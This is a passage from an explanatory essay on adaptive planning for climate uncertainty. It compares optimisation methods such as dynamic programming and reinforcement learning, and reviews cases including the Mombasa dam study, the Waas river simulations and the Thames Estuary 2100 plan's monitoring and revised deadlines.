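*Dynamic programming* finds the best decision for every situation the planner might be in. It starts with the final period and works backwards. Let $V_t(x)$ be the lowest expected cost from period $t$ onwards if the system is in state $x$. Then

$$V_t(x) = \min_u \Big\{ c_t(x,u) + E\big[V_{t+1}(x')\big] \Big\}$$

where $c_t(x,u)$ is the immediate cost of decision $u$, and $x'$ is the next state, which also depends on chance. For the town's power plants, this means first finding the cheapest response to each level of demand, and then going back one step to choose the plant with the lowest average total cost, which is the expandable one.

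The planner in this method knows the present state and the probability of each possible next state, but not which one will occur. If people cannot agree on those probabilities, the modeller can replace the average with the worst case, but that would change the town's choice to the large plant.

The number of possible states is the other obstacle. If six variables describe the system and each can take 11 values, there are about 1.8 million states to evaluate in every period. With eight variables, there are over 214 million. The state must also include anything the planner has learned that affects their expectations. For instance, if the speed of sea-level rise matters, the state must include that speed as well as the present level.

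*Reinforcement learning* can avoid listing all the states. A program makes decisions in a simulator, observes the costs that follow, and gradually adjusts its rule to favour decisions that led to lower costs. It does not need a table of probabilities, but the rule it learns still depends on how often each kind of future appears in the simulator. If rapid sea-level rise is rare in training, the rule is likely to do little to prepare for it.

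The four methods give the planner different information:

| Method | What the computer prepares | What the planner knows at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Pathway optimisation | A sequence of actions and triggers | Whether a trigger has been reached |
| Direct policy search | A rule of a chosen form | The observations that the rule uses |
| Dynamic programming | A decision for every state and period | The present state and the probabilities of what comes next |
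| Reinforcement learning | A rule learned through trial and error | The observations that the modeller supplies |

In all four, the computer can use complete scenarios to prepare the plan, but the planner must not have access to later years when following it. A modeller can break this condition by accident. If the observations include a label such as "high-warming scenario", the planner can build for high warming from the first year. A trend line fitted to the whole century causes the same problem, because its slope in 2030 depends on what happens in 2090.

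## Have adaptive plans done better than fixed ones?

In simulations, adaptive plans have often done better than fixed ones, but not when building everything at once is much cheaper. No real-world adaptive plan has run long enough for anyone to know how a fixed one would have compared.

### A reservoir for Mombasa

Mombasa, Kenya's second-largest city, needed about 150,000 cubic metres of water a day in the late 2010s, and demand was expected to double by 2035. A proposed dam on the Mwache river could supply 150,000 cubic metres a day, but the right size for it depends on how the climate changes. Climate models all project a warmer region but differ on whether it will get wetter or drier.

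Fletcher, Lickley and Strzepek (2019), in *Learning about climate change uncertainty enables flexible water infrastructure planning*, compared three dam designs. The small dam holds 80 million cubic metres and costs $76.5 million, and the large one holds 120 million and costs $99.2 million. The flexible dam starts small and can be raised to the large size later for another $49.6 million. Building both stages costs more than building the large dam at the start.

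The flexible dam is useful only if the city can tell in time that it needs the extra height. Fletcher and colleagues therefore modelled what a planner would learn. They divided the century into 20-year periods and listed 31 possible changes in rainfall, from a 30% fall to a 30% rise. For each change, they calculated how a planner who observed it would revise the forecast by giving more weight to the climate models that had predicted something similar. They treated temperature the same way. For example, if the models project between 0.5 and 1.5 °C of warming over 20 years and the region warms by 1.5 °C, the planner trusts the hotter models more and raises the forecast for the next 20 years. They then used dynamic programming to find the best decision for each combination of temperature, rainfall and existing dam.

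Learning doesn't always reduce the uncertainty that matters. In one example, rainfall rises strongly and the planner becomes almost certain that the small dam is enough. In another, rainfall declines modestly, and the rainfall forecast becomes more precise but the forecast of water shortages becomes less precise, because shortages grow disproportionately as the river shrinks.

The researchers simulated 1,000 climates for each of three cases. The third case assumes the higher demand, which the river could not meet even today. The city therefore builds the large dam regardless and has to choose the size of a desalination plant.

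| What the city is sizing | Discount rate | Most frequent choice | Share of simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dam | 3% | Flexible | 90% |
| Dam | 0% | Large | 80% |
| Desalination plant | 0% | Flexible | Over 80% |

In the first case, the small dam was cheaper than the large one in about 70% of simulations, but shortages made it much more expensive in the rest. The flexible dam cost about as much as the small one in those 70% of simulations, and the option of raising it prevented the worst of the shortages.

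In the second case, flexibility was not worth its cost. The large dam has 50% more capacity than the small one for only 30% more money, so the city gains little by starting small. Discounting had hidden this by making later spending look cheap. At 3% a year, a bill of $49.6 million due in forty years counts as about $15 million today. Without discounting, that bill and any shortages late in the century count in full. The larger desalination plant has 33% more capacity for 27% more money, a much smaller saving, and flexibility is worthwhile there even without discounting.

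In all three cases, the planner used the option to expand in no more than 10% of simulations, so most of the benefit came from avoiding capacity the city turned out not to need. The planner also sometimes did not raise the dam despite modest shortages. It became less willing to raise the dam late in the century, but this is an artifact of ending the calculation in 2100.

Fletcher and colleagues compared the dam designs without using probabilities, under one dry, one moderate and one wet climate and with a 3% discount rate. The maximum regret was $77 million for the small dam, $19 million for the large one and $4 million for the flexible one. This supports the flexible design, although three hand-picked climates are a very small sample.

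A test like this favors the adaptive planner. The planner can choose the large dam whenever that is cheaper on average, so having the flexible design available can never raise its expected cost. Its beliefs also come from 21 climate projections that all assume high emissions. A real planner could face a climate outside that range, and would then learn more slowly or learn the wrong thing. But the study also assumes that climate models will not change, and better models could help a real planner learn faster than the simulated one.

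*Learning and Flexibility for Water Supply Infrastructure Planning under Diverse Uncertainties* (Fletcher, 2018), a doctoral thesis, covers the Mombasa case along with water supply in Melbourne and Riyadh. Flexible planning reduced the expected cost by 9–28% across the three. How it compared with a fixed plan varied considerably with the technology, the savings from building at a larger scale, the discount rate and how much people valued a reliable supply.

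### Two methods on the same river

*Comparing Robust Decision-Making and Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways for model-based decision support* (Kwakkel, Haasnoot and Walker, 2016) covers a wider range of options than the Mombasa case, where the choice was between sizes of one structure. It considers 20 flood measures for the Waas, the invented river from the previous section, including higher dikes, side channels that give the river more room, floating houses and better evacuation. The simulations cover 100 years and combine 30 climate sequences with seven patterns of land use, along with uncertainty about how easily dikes fail and how much damage a flood does.

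The researchers first used robust decision making, revising their plans after each round of tests. They went through four rounds:

| Round | What they tested | Where the serious failures were concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Doing nothing | Severe climate change with urban growth |
| 2 | Five single measures | Moderate or severe climate change with urban growth |
| 3 | Four stronger versions of the best dike plan | Severe climate change with urban growth |
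| 4 | Two adaptive dike plans | Not analysed |

In the first round, flood damage exceeded €50 billion in 972 of 5,000 scenarios. Severe climate change combined with urban growth accounted for 91% of these. If the population fell, there was little need to act even under severe climate change.

The failures in round three suggested that the strongest dikes were necessary only in some futures. In round four, the simulated government therefore starts with dikes that can withstand a flood with a 1-in-500 chance of happening each year. It raises them to the 1-in-1,000 level only if there are signs of severe climate change. The signpost is the number of days a year on which the river is unusually low, averaged over 30 years. Low water is used to guide flood defences because earlier work on the Rhine had found it to be one of the best indicators of climate change. One of the two plans also widens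 the dikes at the start to make them stronger.

Kwakkel and colleagues report that the adaptive plans further reduced costs, damage and casualties. The comparison with fixed plans was not entirely even, because the adaptive plans were developed last, after three rounds of finding faults in the fixed ones. The fixed plans were not completely fixed either. Dutch engineers routinely update the flood that a dike must withstand as they measure new river flows, and the model includes these updates, so dike heights already depended on events. The adaptive plans therefore responded to two kinds of observation rather than one. The signpost may also work less well in a real climate that follows none of the model's three climate scenarios.

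For the second method, adaptive pathways, a computer searched for good sequences of three measures. It tested 1,000 sequences in 200 scenarios each and kept 11. The best plan from robust decision making qualified to join them, because none of the 11 beat it on every criterion. Robust decision making needed only 70,000 model runs, compared with 200,000 for adaptive pathways, but the analysts had examined just 14 policies and could easily have missed a better one.

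The two methods led to different plans, partly because they used different triggers. The pathways moved to the next measure only after a flood of a certain size, while the low-water signpost could prompt the government to act before a flood happened. Kwakkel and colleagues suggest adding that signpost to the pathway search. Both methods produced plans that raise the dikes in steps. This is a good way to start because, in the pathways, the first dike improvement was enough for 50 to 75 years, depending on the climate, whereas a small or medium-sized widening of the river was enough for only a few. But all of the pathways were adaptive, so ranking them against one another doesn't show that adaptive plans do better than fixed ones.

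In both the Mombasa and Waas simulations, the government always acts on the signal, and elections, court challenges to the new dike and funding shortages never get in the way. A fixed plan that builds everything at the start depends much less on future governments, but the simulations don't account for this advantage.

### Games and a flood decision in New Zealand

Staged revelation can also be run as a game, with people in place of the simulated planner. In the Sustainable Delta Game, from the Dutch research institute Deltares, teams manage a stretch of river over a century. They choose measures, learn what the next few decades bring, and choose again with what they have already built still in place.

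Researchers have mainly used such games for teaching. A session can show whether players notice that an early dike has made a later option harder, and whether they will pay to avoid this. It is weak evidence about which plans work best, because players expect surprises and do not risk real losses, such as a house or an election. A few teams playing one or two scenarios also produce too few results to compare adaptive strategies with fixed ones.

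Judy Lawrence, a researcher in New Zealand, and Marjolijn Haasnoot used the game with officials there, including staff of Wellington's regional council. The council had to decide how to protect the city of Lower Hutt from the Hutt River. Giving the river more room meant buying nearby houses, but leaving them in place could make it harder to widen the river later. The council then compared its options as pathways, and analysts used real options analysis to examine whether flexibility was worth paying for. The case is good evidence that a game can help persuade a public body to adopt the method. It isn't yet evidence that the council chose well, because defences against rare floods may not be seriously tested for decades.

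### The Dutch Delta Programme

The Dutch government had to make an early choice about the IJsselmeer, a lake where installing pumps would make it harder to raise the water level later. In 2014 it decided to keep the average winter level unchanged until at least 2050, using pumps when the lake could no longer drain by gravity. It left open a limited rise after that. It also made the summer level more flexible so the lake could store extra fresh water.

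The programme's expert group watches for signs that such choices need to change, including faster sea-level rise. Concern that Antarctica could lose ice faster than expected contributed to the government's decision to start a research programme on sea-level rise in 2019. So the government did respond to a signal, but with research rather than construction. This fits the advice of Haasnoot and colleagues to respond to weak signals with research or design work. This example doesn't show whether the government would respond as readily to a signal that called for an expensive new structure.

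### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

London's plan has a detailed public record of what its managers expected, measured and changed. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published the plan in 2012.

The Thames Barrier is a row of steel gates across the river in east London. The agency closes the gates when a high tide or storm would otherwise send water over the walls upstream. Frequent closures leave less time for maintenance and obstruct ships, so the agency wants to average no more than 50 a year. As the sea rises, the agency can stay within that limit by raising the upstream walls, so that the gates can stay open during higher tides. Eventually the barrier itself will no longer give enough protection against storms.

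The early decision was to maintain the existing defences, raise the walls in stages and postpone a decision on the barrier. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven options. The agency could upgrade the barrier, with or without new areas for storing flood water, or build a new one at either of two sites downstream. The barrier could also have a second set of gates and locks for ships, whether at the current site or either of the new ones. The plan specifies how high the walls must be at each stage, and changes in the forecasts alter only the dates.

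The agency reviews the evidence every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*. The first full update, in 2023, changed several deadlines:

| Action | 2012 plan | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the walls downstream | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise the walls upstream | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose an option for the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
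| Have that option working | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise the upstream walls again | 2100 | 2090 |

### Did the signals change the dates?

The agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, wall condition and the number of barrier closures. Most of the changes in the table do not come from a measured trend crossing a threshold.

The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), which reports the monitoring results, gives two reasons for raising the upstream walls earlier. The agency had adopted a higher forecast of sea-level rise, 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100, and had raised its estimate of today's normal high tides. The second reason can matter as much as the first. If the sea rises by 3.6 millimetres a year, finding that it is already 5 centimetres higher than thought brings a deadline forward by about 14 years, even though the rate of rise hasn't changed. For storm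 tides, which determine the height of the downstream walls, the agency lowered its estimate of the starting level, which on its own might have allowed a later deadline.

The measured rise was close to what the original plan assumed. At Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, the sea rose by an average of 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, and by 3.6 between 1990 and 2018. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), a summary of the first five-year review, had put the rate at about 4.5 millimetres a year for 1999 to 2014, slightly above the plan's projection. Rates over such short periods can vary a lot, which is a good reason not to move a deadline because of one review.

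Barrier closures were an even noisier signal. There were 50 in the year from mid-2013 to mid-2014, but only two other years up to 2020 had more than ten. The agency found no statistically significant increase in closures. If it had treated those 50 as a trigger, it might have been reacting to a single bad winter.

The condition of the walls was a clearer warning sign. The share in acceptable condition fell from 98.6% to 97.5% in about five years, just below the 98% target. The agency responded by prioritising the substandard walls, and it now thinks defences are wearing out faster than expected. According to the Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100*, this faster wear is one reason the plan's estimated cost has risen by around 50% since 2012. The agency put the cost for 2023 to 2100 at £16.2 billion.

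The barrier decision moved from 2050 to 2040 for another reason. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* explains that planning and approval need more time before construction can begin. In 2012, upgrading the barrier and building a new one at Long Reach had looked like the best options. The review found that the costs and benefits of all the options were now much closer, so the agency kept them all open. A plan that had committed to Long Reach in 2012 would have given up alternatives that later looked about as good.

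### What it costs to keep the barrier options open

Until the agency chooses an option, it needs rights to land for all of them. It is looking at areas of 4 square kilometres at Long Reach and 7 at Gravesend, although a barrier would need only part of either. Demand for land along the estuary is very high, so reserving sites that London may never use could prevent other development.

Some of the burden falls on people who gain little from the flexibility. The agency also closes the barrier to reduce river flooding in west London, but plans to stop by 2035 to save closures for tidal floods. It expects flood risk in parts of west London to increase as a result and says it will work with communities on other measures. Simulations that add up costs for a whole city would not show who faces this added risk.

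### A possible change in 2026

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060 instead of in 2070. According to a summary of the report by Greenwich Wire (2026), a local news site, senior officials had told ministers that the agency was using the gates more often than it had anticipated. The IET, an engineering institution, cited an expected cost of at least £20 billion from the same report. That is more than the agency's 2023 estimate for the entire plan, though the two figures may not use the same prices. The agency published a summary of its 15-year monitoring review the same month, so the closure figures up to 2020 are no longer the latest.

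If the government confirms the earlier date, monitoring will have changed the plan's most important deadline. That would be a success for monitoring, but it could also expose a weakness in waiting to decide. The current schedule allows 30 years between choosing an option in 2040 and operating it in 2070. With the same 30 years, an option needed by 2050–2060 would have to be chosen between 2020 and 2030. The agency might therefore have to choose almost immediately, build much faster than planned, or find a way to keep the old barrier reliable for longer.

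It is hard to say whether a fixed plan would have left London better off. A plan with a replacement date of 2070 and no further checks would have been worse, because nobody would have noticed the problem. If London had instead committed to starting on a new barrier in 2012, it would probably have been ready well before 2050, but the city would have paid for it decades earlier and perhaps put it in the wrong place.
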